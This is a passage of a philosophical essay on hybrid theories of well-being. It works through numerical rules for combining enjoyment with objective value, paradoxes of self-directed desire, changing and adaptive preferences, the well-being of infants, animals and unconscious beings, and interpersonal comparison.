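Suppose we had asked Ruth to rate her wants from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, which adds 10 to every E. The sums become 19, 19 and 18, so the order stays the same. The products become 18, 88 and 56, which puts the archive well ahead, although nothing about Ruth has changed. The lesser of the two and amplification also put the archive first. Only the sum works without a true zero. For the other rules, zero has to be the point at which she has no attitude either way, just as "twice as hot" makes sense only on a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero. A questionnaire on which people rate their enjoyment from 1 to 7 has no such point.

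The sum has the opposite weakness, because it depends on the size of the units. If we double every E, the sums become 17, 10 and 12, and the shore comes first, while the products all double and stay in the same order. Sarch suggests defining one unit of happiness as the amount a reasonable person would trade for one unit of success in worthwhile projects, which we find by comparing our judgements about many such trades. This is sensible, but it requires us to judge how much enjoyment is worth how much achievement before we can apply the rule, so we can't use the rule as independent support for those judgements.

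Multiplying also goes wrong with negative numbers. Suppose a clerk's job is to humiliate people who come to him for help, and he hates it. If the job scores (−6, −5), the product is +30, and it rises further if he comes to hate the job more. Amplification gives −11 + 30k, which is negative when k is 1/4 but positive once k is more than about 0.37. Hurka might welcome a small positive term here, since he thinks a fitting dislike of something bad may add value, but surely not one large enough to make the job good for the clerk.

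The product has another strange result when only one number is negative. Suppose a violinist dislikes playing, and we score her attitude at −3. Playing a trivial piece worth 2 gives −6, and playing a great one worth 8 gives −24. Her dislike is the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that playing the better piece is four times as bad for her. The simplest remedy is to multiply only when both numbers are positive and use a separate rule for all other cases.

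Sarch discusses a more developed product rule, for projects. At any moment, a project contributes your level of success in it, times its importance to you, times its worthiness. You add up these contributions across all your projects and all the moments of your life. If failure counts as negative success, then failing (−2) at an important (5) but vicious (−3) project contributes +30. This is less absurd than the clerk's case, because Raz thought that failing at a worthless goal could be a blessing in disguise. But the rule implies more than that a failed poisoner is better off than a successful one. It also implies, less plausibly, that each failure improves his life as much as a success at something worthwhile would.

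We also have to score each thing separately, because the enjoyment has to be *of* the good thing. Hurka's reader enjoys a bar of chocolate while reading a fine poem that gives him no enjoyment. With enjoyment listed first and objective value second, the poem scores (0,5) and the chocolate (5,0), so each product is 0 and so is their sum. If we add up his enjoyment and his objective goods before multiplying, we get (5,5) and a product of 25, the same as if he had loved the poem.

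If we score things separately, the total can depend on how finely we divide them. Suppose we split the museum year into two half-years and score each (2,2). Each product is 4, so the total is 8 instead of 16. We can avoid this by treating one factor as an amount and the other as a degree. Half a year contains half as much enjoyment, but the work is just as worthwhile, so each half scores (2,4) and the total is still 16. Sarch's rule for projects works this way, because a project's worthiness doesn't shrink when we consider a shorter period.

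### Madonna or Miles Davis

In Heathwood's concert example, a friend would love to hear Madonna but would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, whose music is worthier. We can score each concert for enjoyment and worth, in that order, giving Madonna (10, 2) and Davis (3, 9).

| Rule | Madonna (10,2) | Davis (3,9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 12 |
| Product | 20 | 27 |
| The lesser of the two | 2 | 3 |
| Amplification, k = 1/4 | 17 | 18.75 |

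The sum gives a tie, and the other three rules rank the Davis concert higher for her. Amplification does so for any positive k. Heathwood thinks Davis is the wrong concert if we want to give her the best evening for *her*, and that is hard to dispute for a single evening.

Woodard replies that a hybrid theory can give priority to enjoyment. Under the sum, multiplying E by any weight above 1 before adding G favours Madonna. Amplification needs a weight above 1 + k, because the weight also has to offset the extra credit that Davis gets from the combination. Under a product, weighting E multiplies both scores by the same amount and so doesn't change their order, but we can square E instead, which gives Madonna 200 and Davis 81. Taking the lesser of the two has the perverse result that we have to count enjoyment for *less* to favour Madonna. If we halve every E, the scores are 2 for Madonna and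 1.5 for Davis. This happens because only the smaller number counts, so raising E makes it less likely to determine the score.

A theorist can also drop one of the terms. Hurka suggests that we can read John Stuart Mill's theory of higher pleasures this way. On this reading, every pleasure has some value, and reading poetry without pleasure has none, but a pleasure in poetry is worth more than an equal pleasure in something lower. The formula is E + kEG. With k at 1/4, Madonna scores 15 and Davis 9.75, and Madonna leads as long as k is less than 1. On the opposite theory, G + kEG, only objective goods have value of their own, and enjoyment can only increase that value. With the same k, Madonna scores 7 and Davis 15.75, so the friend should go to Davis.

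Any weight that favours enjoyment will affect other cases too. If we add the scores, a weight above 1 makes Madonna the better choice for the friend, but it also makes the shore the better choice for Ruth. Someone who thinks Ruth should choose the archive could reasonably say that a year of friendship and discovery deserves a much higher G than one good concert. But a year of delight at the shore also deserves a higher E than one ecstatic evening. It would be better to settle on scores for both cases before choosing the weight.

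The concert case may also have a simpler explanation. The 9 measures how good Davis's music is, when it should measure how good it is for the friend to *hear* it. If she only mildly enjoys the music, she may be missing much of what makes it great. If we lower the worth of her evening with Davis to 4, making it (3,4), Madonna wins under the sum, the product and amplification, without any weights. This won't help with a listener who fully understands the music and still prefers Madonna, but it suggests that some of the apparent conflict comes from scoring the music instead of its value to the listener.

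### Rules whose weights shift

The rules so far score each thing in a person's life regardless of what else she has. Sarch argues that adding up the scores this way can't be right. Suppose Jerry gets 400 units of happiness from his magazine but has no success in anything worthwhile. Kerry has 100 units of happiness from the same kind of reading and 100 units of success in worthwhile projects. By this sum, Jerry's life is twice as good as Kerry's, but Sarch thinks Kerry's accomplishments may well make up for the pleasure she lacks.

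One remedy he considers is to set minimum levels for happiness and success. A life that falls below either minimum can't reach the level of a minimally good life, however much it has of the other. If both minimums are 10, a minimally good life scores 20, so Jerry stays below 20 and Kerry gets about 200. Extra happiness still helps Jerry, but by less and less as he approaches 20.

The problem arises at the minimum. If Jerry had 400 units of happiness and just under 10 of success, he would score less than 20, but slightly more success would raise his score to about 410. Even if we smoothed out this jump, a trivial accomplishment could transform his life, which is very hard to believe. Sarch prefers a different function, the Discount/Inflation Theory, and also recommends it in *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012), after arguing that the simplest way of combining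 the components fails.

Hurka describes a gentler alternative he calls balancing. The less you have of one good relative to another, the more an extra unit of it is worth relative to an extra unit of the other. He gives no formula, but adding square roots has this effect. Someone with 100 units of pleasure and 4 of knowledge scores 10 + 2 = 12. Five more units of knowledge would raise her score by 1, while five more units of pleasure would raise it by only about a quarter. If she had 52 units of each instead, the same total of 104, she would score about 14.4.

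Balancing still allows a life of mindless pleasure to be good. On the square-root formula, 208 units of pleasure and no knowledge are worth as much as 52 of each. Hurka acknowledges that enough of one good could make up for having none of the other, and claims only that for most people in most circumstances, the best available life will contain a mixture. This seems a sensible position, because it discourages one-sided lives without any sudden jumps and doesn't imply that harmless pleasures or unenjoyed achievements are worthless.

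Balancing rewards a life for containing both pleasure and objective goods, even if the person doesn't enjoy those goods. Hurka's reader enjoys his chocolate but not the poem, so he gets credit for variety under balancing but no extra credit under amplification. A theorist who cares about variety and about loving good things can use both rules, but she shouldn't use examples of lopsided lives as evidence that enjoying the good has special value.

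Jennifer Hawkins proposed in 2010 that the weights should shift with a person's mood. As Woodard explains, her theory combines informed preferences with how the person feels, and doesn't use objective value. Someone who is depressed enough may judge everything in her life worthless, and it would be a mistake to rely on that judgement. Hawkins calls the point where moods start to distort judgement in this way the "limiting line for affect". A person's informed preferences take priority in ranking her possible lives when her mood is above the line, and how she feels takes priority when it is below.

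Suppose the line is at −5. One possible life has a mood of 6, but she would prefer another with a mood of 2. Both are above the line, so the one she prefers is better for her. Of two lives with moods of −6 and −9, the first is better, even if in her misery she would choose the second. This rule has the advantage of needing no exchange rate between moods and preferences. But if priority is strict, a very slight preference outweighs any amount of good feeling above the line, which seems to give preferences too much weight.

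We could adapt the idea to theories with objective goods by giving priority to relief from misery below the line and letting knowledge or achievement count more above it. The switch would need a different justification, though, because depression makes a person's preferences less reliable but doesn't make her knowledge less objectively valuable.

Bronski's theory, hybrid holism, is closer to amplification. Pleasure has some value even when its object has none, objective goods have some value even when nobody enjoys them, and each is worth much more when the other is present. Bronski adds that what is good for someone depends on her "narrative self", roughly the values and concerns through which she makes sense of her life. The order of events also matters, because later success can partly redeem earlier suffering. If a struggle lowers well-being by 6 and a success raises it by 10, simple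 addition gives a gain of 4 in either order. A theorist who halves the harm of redeemed suffering would get 7 when the struggle comes first.

This is meant to answer pessimists, who think that the suffering in most lives outweighs the good. It needs some care, since pessimists will suspect that a rule that discounts suffering after the fact is wishful thinking.

The narrative self also makes it less clear that each factor counts on its own. Bronski says that contemplation would benefit a man who has no interest in it, but also that a person's narrative self limits which human capacities matter to her well-being. If the man's indifference means that contemplation is not good for him, its G is effectively zero, and the theory gives the same result as multiplying the factors. Similarly, Bronski allows that trivial pleasures count for nothing in the life of someone who doesn't care about them.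 To maintain that each factor counts on its own, Bronski would have to say that the narrative self can change the size of a benefit but never reduce it to zero.

### Whether the combination adds anything

The term kEG in the amplification formula stands for value that neither the attitude nor the good thing has alone. The principle of organic unities, which goes back to G. E. Moore, allows for such value, but we still need a reason to think that k is more than zero.

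Hurka asks what each part is worth without the other, because if neither has value alone, the value of the whole must come from their combination. His Picasso, who paints only for money, is a case of G without E. Multiplying G by E gives the painting no value for him, but Hurka thinks it has some. Hurka gives this Picasso other pleasures partly because balancing could otherwise explain our reaction. In a joyless life, even a little pleasure might be worth more than any single achievement, so we might dismiss the achievements because the life lacks pleasure.

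Aristotle's pleasure in his largely false physics is a case of E without G. Hurka thinks this pleasure was worth a good deal, and he says the same about wanting knowledge that you know you lack.

These judgements give us less reason to assign extra value to the combination. Suppose knowledge is worth 6 and a fitting pleasure in it is worth 4. Someone who is bored by what she knows is 4 worse off than someone who knows the same things and enjoys them. Aristotle, who has the pleasure without the knowledge, is 6 worse off. We would expect both differences if the values simply add up to 10. To establish an organic unity, we would have to be confident that having both is worth more than 10, and Hurka doubts that our intuitions are precise enough for this.

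A direct test would compare four people. One physicist knows the laws of motion and enjoys knowing them, and another knows them but is bored. Aristotle enjoys his false beliefs, and a second Aristotle has the same beliefs but is bored. If k is more than zero, enjoyment must make a bigger difference to the physicist's well-being than to Aristotle's. Perhaps it does, but we can easily be misled by the thought that Aristotle would lose his pleasure if he learned the truth. That thought concerns how secure his pleasure is, not how valuable it is while it lasts.

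Hurka also considers pleasure in other people's happiness. Suppose you are glad because you believe, correctly, that a friend is happy. Her happiness is good, and so is your gladness, but Hurka doubts that the truth of your belief adds any further value. He accepts that a defender of organic unities could reply that this case is different, because your friend's happiness is not part of your own well-being. Still, the example is some evidence against the extra value.

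When every score is positive, a product can rank options exactly as a sum on a different scale would. The shore, archive and museum scores are all powers of two, so we could replace each E and G with the number of times we have to double 1 to reach it. The shore becomes (3,0), the archive (0,3) and the museum (2,2). Adding these gives 3, 3 and 4, the same order as the product gave. So if we can only say which option is better, and not by how much, we can't tell from our ranking of options with positive scores whether the combination has extra value or we have merely stretched the scale.

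Zeros are different, because no amount of doubling turns 1 into 0. We can therefore use cases in which one factor is absent to test whether joint necessity is true, even if we know nothing about the scale. Ajay's nightly drink, which has no particular worth, is a stronger reason to reject the product than any case in which both factors are present. But his case doesn't show whether k is more than zero. A theorist who shares Hurka's doubts can set k at zero and rely on balancing to deal with people like Jerry.

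### Wanting one's life to go badly

Every rule that lets desires count on their own has trouble with the desire to be badly off. Suppose Nora feels so guilty that she wants her life to go badly. Satisfying this desire would add 5 to her well-being, and frustrating it would subtract 5. Her life goes badly if her total well-being is below zero.

If everything else in her life comes to 8, the stable answer is that she scores 3. If the desire were satisfied, her total would be 13, so her life would be going well and the desire would not be satisfied after all. If it is frustrated, her total is 3, so her life is still going well and the desire is indeed frustrated.

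If everything else comes to only 2, no score is consistent. If her desire is satisfied, she scores 7, which means it is frustrated. If it is frustrated, she scores −3, which means it is satisfied. The same happens whenever the rest of her life comes to at least −5 but less than 5.

*A new paradox for well-being subjectivism* (Davies 2023) quotes a case from Ben Bradley in which Epimenides wants an apple, fails to get it and loses 5. He also has a desire of strength 10 that his life go badly. If that desire is satisfied, his total is +5, so his life goes well and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, his total is −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

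Heathwood argues that the desire to be badly off is no threat to the desire theory, and in some cases this is right. If the rest of Nora's life came to −8, satisfying this desire would add 5 and bring her total to −3. She would still be badly off, so she would have what she wants, and having it would do her some good. But this doesn't help with totals near zero.

Adding objective goods to the theory does not solve the problem either. They might raise Nora from 2 to 8, where the theory gives an answer, but they might equally raise someone from −8 to 2, where it gives none. Requiring that what she wants also be worth having does help, at least if a bad life has a G of exactly zero. Her desire then counts for nothing, and she scores 2. If satisfying the desire is instead bad for her, at −5, and frustrating it makes no difference, there are two consistent answers. Either her life goes badly and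 she scores −3, or it goes well and she scores 2, and the rule does not determine which.

*Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) removes the contradiction by letting desires be satisfied to different degrees. Suppose Nora's desire is completely satisfied at a total of −10, completely frustrated at +10, and partly satisfied in between. If the rest of her life comes to 2, the desire is about 43 per cent satisfied and takes away two-thirds of a point, leaving a stable total of one and a third. This solution fits someone who wants her life to go as badly as possible better than someone who only wants it to fall below a certain level.

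Theories based on what people judge to be good for them have another possible reply. Davies notes that it is incoherent to judge it good for you in itself that something is bad for you in itself, so a theorist who counts only coherent judgements can ignore Nora's judgement. But Davies also describes Pythagoras, who has an aversion to the number ten. Nine of his judgements about what is good for him have come true, and his well-being is exactly neutral. He also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of these judgements came true. If this last judgement comes true, then ten have come true, which means that it hasn't. If it doesn't come true, then only nine have, which means that it has.

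This judgement is coherent, since it could easily have come true if Pythagoras had been less lucky with the others. Davies compares him to a customer who wants two cakes and can afford only one. If a theorist excluded values that can't in fact be fulfilled together, someone who values being both a chef and an accountant would lose nothing by giving up accountancy to become a chef. Davies thinks that such choices are hard because we do lose something. A rule that requires worth avoids the problem, provided that staying below ten has no worth, but it also implies that Ajay gains nothing from his drink.

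Nora's paradox disappears if the rest of her life is good enough, but Pythagoras's doesn't, because it depends on how many of his judgements come true, not on how well off he is. If everything else in his life came to 8, and the last judgement either added or subtracted 5, his total would be 13 or 3. His life would go well in both cases, but we couldn't say which total was right.

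## Applying the theory when preferences change, are stifled or are absent

Any rule for combining wants with worth needs a figure for how much the person wants each option. Asking Ruth how much she wants her year by the sea won't provide that figure if her answer would depend on which year she chose.

### Preferences that depend on the choice

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes someone who is deciding whether to marry and will prefer whichever life she doesn't choose. If she marries, she will adopt exacting ideals about marriage, find that hers falls short, and prefer being single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will prefer being married.

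In the table, a positive number means she favours that life as a whole, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| | Attitude to married life | Attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Each row gives a different standard for judging the two lives, and the standards disagree. Bykvist argues that there is a worse problem, because a desire theorist will be inclined to accept both of these principles:

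- A life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while living it.
- If you would prefer one life to another whichever of them you were living, the first is better for you.

Desires determine what is good in the first principle, and preferences determine what is better in the second. The second principle has no implication for the original marriage case, but changing only the top row makes the two principles conflict. Suppose that if she marries she will be indifferent to married life (0) and dislike the idea of being single (−2). She now prefers marriage in both rows, so marriage is better for her. But married life isn't good for her, because she would be indifferent to it while living it, and single life is good for her, because she would favour it at 6. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the principles contradict each other.

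Counting only informed preferences removes some of these cases. Many people want to be married only if they will still want it once they are married, so they would lose the desire if they learned that they won't. But ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. You may now want to be honest in ten years' time, even if you learn that by then you will be dishonest and no longer care.

We might instead use the preferences the person actually has. In another of Bykvist's examples, you can become a philosopher in Oxford or a folk fiddler in Sweden, and you will prefer whichever life you choose. The philosopher's life is then better for you only if you become a philosopher, so this proposal can't help you decide.

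Bykvist's own solution is to keep the first principle and give up the second. We should compare how she would feel about married life if she were married with how she would feel about single life if she were single. These are the numbers on the diagonal of the table, −2 and 6, so it would be better for her to stay single. The 8 doesn't count, because it measures how she would feel about married life if she were single. We also shouldn't subtract anything for her regret at not marrying, because the 6 measures her attitude to her life as a whole, including that regret.

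This requires us to compare the attitudes of two possible versions of the same person. Bykvist thinks such comparisons are commonplace, since we readily say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. It is easy to compare a life someone would dislike with one she would like, but harder if she would like both for different reasons. Shogenji (2025), in *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, makes nearly the same comparison, but allows that sometimes neither life is better. A contented musician may realise that she would have had no regrets as a philosopher either, without thinking that the two lives are exactly equal.

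The same problem affects the suggestion that a person's preferences can settle her choice between two equally worthwhile careers, such as cellist and marine biologist. If she would come to prefer whichever career she pursued, her preferences don't pick one out. We would have to ask how much she would favour each career while pursuing it.

Objective goods do not remove the contradiction. Bykvist points out that it also arises for theories that require both worth and a favouring attitude, if they let preferences break ties between equally worthwhile lives. It also arises for theories that add worth and attitude together. Suppose married life and single life are each worth 3, and we add this to a score for how she would feel about each life while living it. In the revised example, marriage scores 0 + 3 = 3 and single life scores 6 + 3 = 9, although she would prefer marriage in either case. So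 a hybrid theorist who scores lives this way has to give up the second principle too, even for lives of equal worth.

If the two lives differ in objective worth, that may settle the choice. In the original table, single life scores 8 points higher than marriage on Bykvist's comparison. It scores 2 points higher if we use only the attitudes she would have if married, and 2 points lower if we use only those she would have if single. If we simply add objective worth to these scores, marriage is better on all three standards when its worth is more than 8 points higher, and single life is better on all three when its worth is more than 2 points higher. When the difference is smaller, we first have to decide which attitudes count. If a theorist requires both worth and a favouring attitude, and judges each life by the attitudes she would have in it, no amount of worth could make this marriage good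 for her.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational, informed and autonomous. Without an assumption like this, his rule would recommend any life that would make you fond of it, no matter how it did so. People often come to want less when they can't have more, like Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the resulting preferences *adaptive*.

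Imagine that Lina's family takes her out of school. At first she is miserable, but she reads in secret, keeps up with her classmates and teaches her younger sister what she learns. After a few years she decides that education isn't for women like her. She is now fairly content, but she has stopped reading and lost touch with her friends.

| | Satisfaction | Objective goods | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
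| While she still wants to learn | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| After she adapts | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Adapting has made Lina much better off if only satisfied preferences count, but slightly worse off if we add satisfaction and objective goods with equal weight. The second result is sensitive to the weights, since adapting would have made her better off if we gave satisfaction more than 1.25 times the weight of objective goods.

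Adding objective goods also doesn't imply that adapting is always bad for people. Suppose Lina had already lost her books and friends while she still wanted to learn. Adapting would then have changed her scores from (2,2) to (6,2), doubling her total. An injured dancer who comes to love choreography has also adapted to her circumstances, and it would be strange to count this against her. Most people's ambitions have adapted to some extent. For example, few people who wanted to be astronauts as children are still upset that they didn't become one. What a person gave up in order to adapt matters more than whether they adapted. Lina would presumably have done far better if her family had let her stay at school, so we can blame them whether or not adapting was good for her afterwards.

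A common worry is that such theories license paternalism. If someone can be content and still be badly off, officials or relatives who think they know better may feel entitled to interfere. The usual reply is that a theory of well-being is about what is good for Lina, not what anyone may impose on her. She may have a right to make her own decisions even when they are bad for her. As Sobel argued about the woman who cares more for a rain forest than for her career, respecting people involves more than promoting their well-being.

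Imposing objective goods on someone may also fail to benefit her. Suppose an official forces Lina, whose preferences have adapted, to attend classes. Her objective goods rise from 2 to 5, but her satisfaction falls from 6 to 1, so her total falls from 8 to 6. Making classes available and letting her decide would be better.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't fully remove the worry. If we usually have some reason to do what is good for people, then a theory that implies Lina is badly off gives us some reason to intervene, even if her rights outweigh that reason. But a pure preference theory has a similar risk. If only preference satisfaction matters, an official could benefit frustrated people by persuading them to want less, which is roughly what Lina's family did.

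Richard Arneson once defended a preference theory partly because it would let the state avoid judging what is good for people. In a 1990 passage quoted by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, he described the good as "an empty basket" that each person fills according to her own considered evaluations. Voorhoeve argues that the case for this view is weaker than it looks, because people also care about which preferences they have, and these higher-order preferences can change too. When Lina was reading in secret, she would have hated to become someone who didn't want to learn. Now she may be glad that she no longer wants to. An official who wants to follow Lina's own evaluations still has to choose between her earlier and later ones.

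### Which desires it is good to form

By 1999 Arneson was defending an objective list theory. His essay *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2017) opens with *Wuthering Heights*. Heathcliff's life revolves around his love for Catherine long after her death, and this frustrated love makes him destructive. Catherine marries another man on a whim, though she compares her feelings for her husband to foliage and her love for Heathcliff to the rocks beneath. Would it have been better for them not to fall in love?

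A desire theorist can say that Heathcliff would have been better off without his passion, because such a strong desire was frustrated for most of his life. But if only satisfaction counts, it seems that we should cultivate strong desires for things we are certain to get, as Parfit's addict does. A preference-sensitive theorist can also consider what a desire leads someone to do. A scientist who badly wants to cure a disease may never succeed, and her failure may count against her well-being. Forming the desire may still be good for her if it brings her decades of discovery and close friendships with her colleagues. Heathcliff's passion, though deep, brought him very few goods of this kind.

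Shogenji tries to explain, without appealing to objective goods, how desires can be defective. On his theory, your life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions you are aware of then match what you value then. What you value now is defective if you would regret getting it. You would regret it, in his sense, if some alternative would have suited you better, judging each outcome by the values you would have in it.

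In Shogenji's example, you can become a modestly successful musician or live a life of idleness and indulgence, and you currently value the two equally. If you become a musician, you will spend time with people who share your interests and come to value that life more. If you choose idleness, you will gradually get bored. Once idle, you may find a musician's self-discipline unappealing, but you can still imagine how it would seem to you if you were a musician. Shogenji concludes that you should choose music and also learn to enjoy practising. So his theory offers guidance on what to value as well as how to get what you already value.

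This lets a subjectivist explain when Lina's adapted values are defective. If she could go back to school and would then be satisfied at 8, her adapted values are defective because they leave her at 6. If school is closed to her, adapting was the best she could do. Shogenji recommends keeping our values malleable so that we can change them when a goal turns out to be unattainable, and he connects this with the Buddhist ideal of non-attachment. This is sensible advice for someone recovering from an injury or a bereavement.

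But education can also make people restless. Suppose Lina would be satisfied at only 6 whether or not she went back to school. Shogenji's theory then gives no reason to think going back would be better for her. He thinks nearly everyone should learn to value knowledge and health because we need them to sustain almost any life we might want, and he suggests this may explain why they appear on objective lists. But that gives Lina no reason to go back if her quiet life is secure and she needs no more knowledge to sustain it. Anyone who thinks she has still lost something will need to include at least one objective good in their theory.

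Shogenji would object that any such good is alienating for people who don't care about it, and that the choice of goods is arbitrary. He judges a conception of well-being by whether it gives a person good reasons to pursue it and shows her how to achieve it, and he refuses to test theories against judgements about cases like Lina's. But this method doesn't avoid the dispute about alienation, because he assumes that an objective good gives no such reason to someone who doesn't value it, and objective list theorists deny that.

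### Infants and animals

Theorists often respond to foolish or shallow desires by counting only more sophisticated attitudes, such as a person's values, informed desires or satisfaction with her life as a whole. But newborns and mice have no values and no view of their lives as a whole. If only these attitudes count, nothing is good or bad for them, which is very hard to believe. Yet foolish desires seem to count again if simpler attitudes count for everybody. Eden Lin argued in 2017 that nearly all existing subjectivist theories have trouble with newborns.

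One response is to let the attitude that determines well-being depend on what the individual is capable of, so that pleasure counts for a newborn, while an adult's well-being depends on her considered values. Lin objects that gaining a new ability could then be disastrous. Suppose a child who is full of pleasure becomes able to make value judgements but hasn't yet made any. Her pleasure would stop counting, and her well-being would fall to zero even though she felt the same. A weaker version would avoid the drop to zero by counting simpler attitudes for less once someone is capable of more sophisticated ones, but it would still imply that the child's well-being falls just because she gained the ability.

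A hybrid theorist can give a simpler account, in which the same basic attitude, such as liking or being attracted to something, matters to the well-being of newborns, mice and adults. She doesn't need sophisticated attitudes to explain what is missing from the life of an adult who only counts blades of grass, because she can say that it lacks knowledge and achievement. This seems to be an advantage over pure subjectivism, at least for people who already believe in objective goods.

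Some hybrid theories say that something benefits us only if we like it and it is objectively good. If pleasure isn't on their list of objective goods, a newborn's pleasure in warm milk and a dog's pleasure in chasing a stick may not benefit them. Adding pleasure to the list would avoid this, but it would also imply that someone who enjoys counting blades of grass benefits from doing so. Theories that require a desire for each good also face the objection that people can lack desires for things that would be good for them. This objection applies much more widely to animals, since a mouse, for example, doesn't want knowledge for its own sake.

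If being liked or being objectively good is enough alone to make something good for a creature, the milk is good for the newborn and the stick is good for the dog because each likes it. Loving care may also be good for the newborn before she has any attitude to it. The difficulty is saying which objective goods apply to which creatures. Knowing no history doesn't make a dog badly off, for example. The theory will probably have to connect the goods with what each kind of creature can do, which brings it closer to perfectionism.

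### Beings without consciousness

We can want things without being conscious of wanting them. For example, you may have wanted for years to finish a series of novels, although you rarely think about it (Mogensen 2024, *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*). Many philosophers think that desires in the behavioural sense don't require consciousness. If they are right, and satisfied desires are good for whoever has them, it seems that beings with no consciousness could be better or worse off.

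Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford both argue this way and accept the conclusion. Mogensen points out that there are good arguments that corporations literally have beliefs and desires, so Kagan and Bradford may have to say that corporations have well-being, even though we "do not feel sympathy for Samsung".

The possibility of unconscious beings with desires matters for hybrid theories as well as for pure desire theories. If satisfied desire is one good among several, a being whose desires can be satisfied can still benefit. If the desire must be for something worthwhile, the question is whether an unconscious being could want and get something worthwhile. The problem may be even greater for theories on which objective goods benefit people regardless of their attitudes. If an unconscious being could know or achieve something, such a theory would seem to imply that this was good for it even if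 it had no desires.

Mogensen thinks the argument about corporations goes wrong because it counts behavioural desires. Like Heathwood, he counts only attraction, which he thinks involves a positive emotion or something similar, or at least a disposition to have one. Corporations don't have emotions, so on this view getting what they want doesn't benefit them.

Mogensen argues that emotions can be unconscious, so a being may not have to be conscious to benefit. For example, a driver whose car is out of control may realise how frightened she was only when the car has stopped and she sees how deeply her nails have dug into the steering wheel. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, participants saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces did not change how participants said they felt, but affected how much of a drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Critics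 reply that the participants may have had conscious feelings that were too slight or brief to report.

Even if unconscious emotions exist, they might not matter to well-being. Mogensen tests this with Kagan's story about a planet of robots that are not conscious but make art, form friendships and have families. You capture a small robot and are about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs you to stop. Kagan thinks that cutting it open would obviously be wrong, because the robots have preferences that guide what they do. Mogensen agrees but thinks that the robots' emotions explain why it would be wrong, since corporations also have such preferences and breaking one up doesn't horrify us. He doesn't put much weight on the example, because it is hard to imagine a mother pleading desperately without also imagining that she feels something.

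Mogensen concludes that we should give at least modest credence to the view that a being with emotions could have well-being without consciousness. He is more confident that satisfied desires benefit only beings with something like positive emotion. The first claim could matter for flies, which show possible signs of emotion although it is uncertain whether they are conscious. After a shadow repeatedly passes overhead, they stay agitated for tens of seconds, and an anti-anxiety drug makes them more willing to explore open spaces. The second claim may imply that some AI systems don't benefit from having their desires satisfied. Several theories hold that emotions involve monitoring one's own bodily states, and large language models typically have no body to monitor. Mogensen adds that such theories may describe only how emotions work in animals.

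David Chalmers imagines conscious creatures who have serious intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure or pain. Mogensen thinks that satisfying their desires doesn't benefit them if they have no emotions of any kind. He notes that they could still benefit in other ways if satisfied desire isn't the only good. A theorist who lets objective goods count alone can therefore say that these creatures' discoveries are good for them, but a theorist who requires both worth and attraction can't.

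Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, argues that a being can be better or worse off if and only if it has the capacity for consciousness. The capacity is enough, so people in dreamless sleep still count. He separates two questions that philosophers often conflate: what makes someone better off, and what makes something the kind of thing that can be better or worse off at all. His claim about consciousness answers only the second. Lee compares well-being to weight. An object's mass determines its weight, but an object with mass has no weight unless it is subject to gravity. Similarly, even if a thermostat had desires and satisfied them, it wouldn't be better off, because it isn't conscious.

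A hybrid theorist can accept this without changing her list of goods. A satisfied desire may still benefit you if you never find out about it, as long as you are a conscious being. Lee's condition also fills a gap in the combination rules. Under those rules, a stone scores zero because it has no attitudes and no objective goods, but a stone actually has no level of well-being at all, not even a neutral one. By contrast, Lee thinks a conscious being who could only ever experience neutral shades of grey would have a well-being of exactly zero. The difference is like that between a photon, which has zero electric charge, and the number three, which has no charge of any amount.

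Lee supports his view partly by pointing out how odd it is to ask whether your houseplant has a life worth living, or whether your life is better than Microsoft's. Saying that sunlight is good for plants doesn't commit us to thinking that plants have well-being, since we also say that alcohol is bad for your liver, and few people think that livers have well-being. He also explains how someone might seem to be harmed after permanently losing consciousness. If a person's enemies slander her after her death and this is bad for her, it is bad for her as she was when alive and conscious.

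Kagan's robots are probably the hardest case for Lee. But Lee points out that it might be wrong to destroy a plant because it is valuable in itself, even if nothing can be good or bad *for* the plant. He could say the same about the small robot. Mogensen similarly suggests that Chalmers's creatures may deserve respect even if nothing can benefit them. So our horror at cutting up the robot may show that it matters morally without showing that it has well-being to lose.

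## Comparing and measuring the well-being of different people

We may need to know which of two people is better off, for example to decide whom to help. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) takes as its starting point that some such comparisons are true. Greaves and Lederman think that they are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, and that someone who gives five dollars for a mosquito net loses much less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain from it. The first claim compares levels of well-being and the second compares gains and losses. A theory on which neither claim could be true would be very hard to believe.

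### Why preferences give no common scale

A person's preferences rank her own options. Ruth prefers the shore year to the museum year, and the museum year to the archive year. We can learn more by asking her about gambles. If she is indifferent between getting the museum year for certain and a coin toss between the other two, standard decision theory puts the museum year halfway between them. We could then score her three years 10, 5 and 0, but 100, 50 and 0 would fit her preferences equally well, as would 1,010, 1,005 and 1,000. The same is true for her cousin Ben, so we can't tell from their preferences whether Ben's best year is better for him than Ruth's worst year is for her.

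Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, start from the principle that two people with the same circumstances and the same preferences are equally well off. This principle is hard to deny, but it doesn't help us compare people whose preferences differ.

One common way to compare people's well-being is to score everybody's worst possible life 0 and best possible life 1. This assumes that everyone would be equally well off at their best, which is doubtful if some people can imagine nothing better than a quiet life and others want a great deal more. Adler suggests choosing two sets of circumstances, one very good and one very bad, such that we judge everyone in the same set to be equally well off whatever their preferences. This fixes the scale, but the judgement doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

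An objective component can provide a basis for comparison. If friendship and knowledge are good for everyone, we can compare how much of each Ruth and Ben have. We still need to know how much each good counts, and objective theorists rarely say. Adler and Decancq know of no ready-made answer in that literature, and practical measures such as the United Nations' Human Development Index mostly take averages. One appealing solution is to use a shared list of goods and let each person's preferences set the weights.

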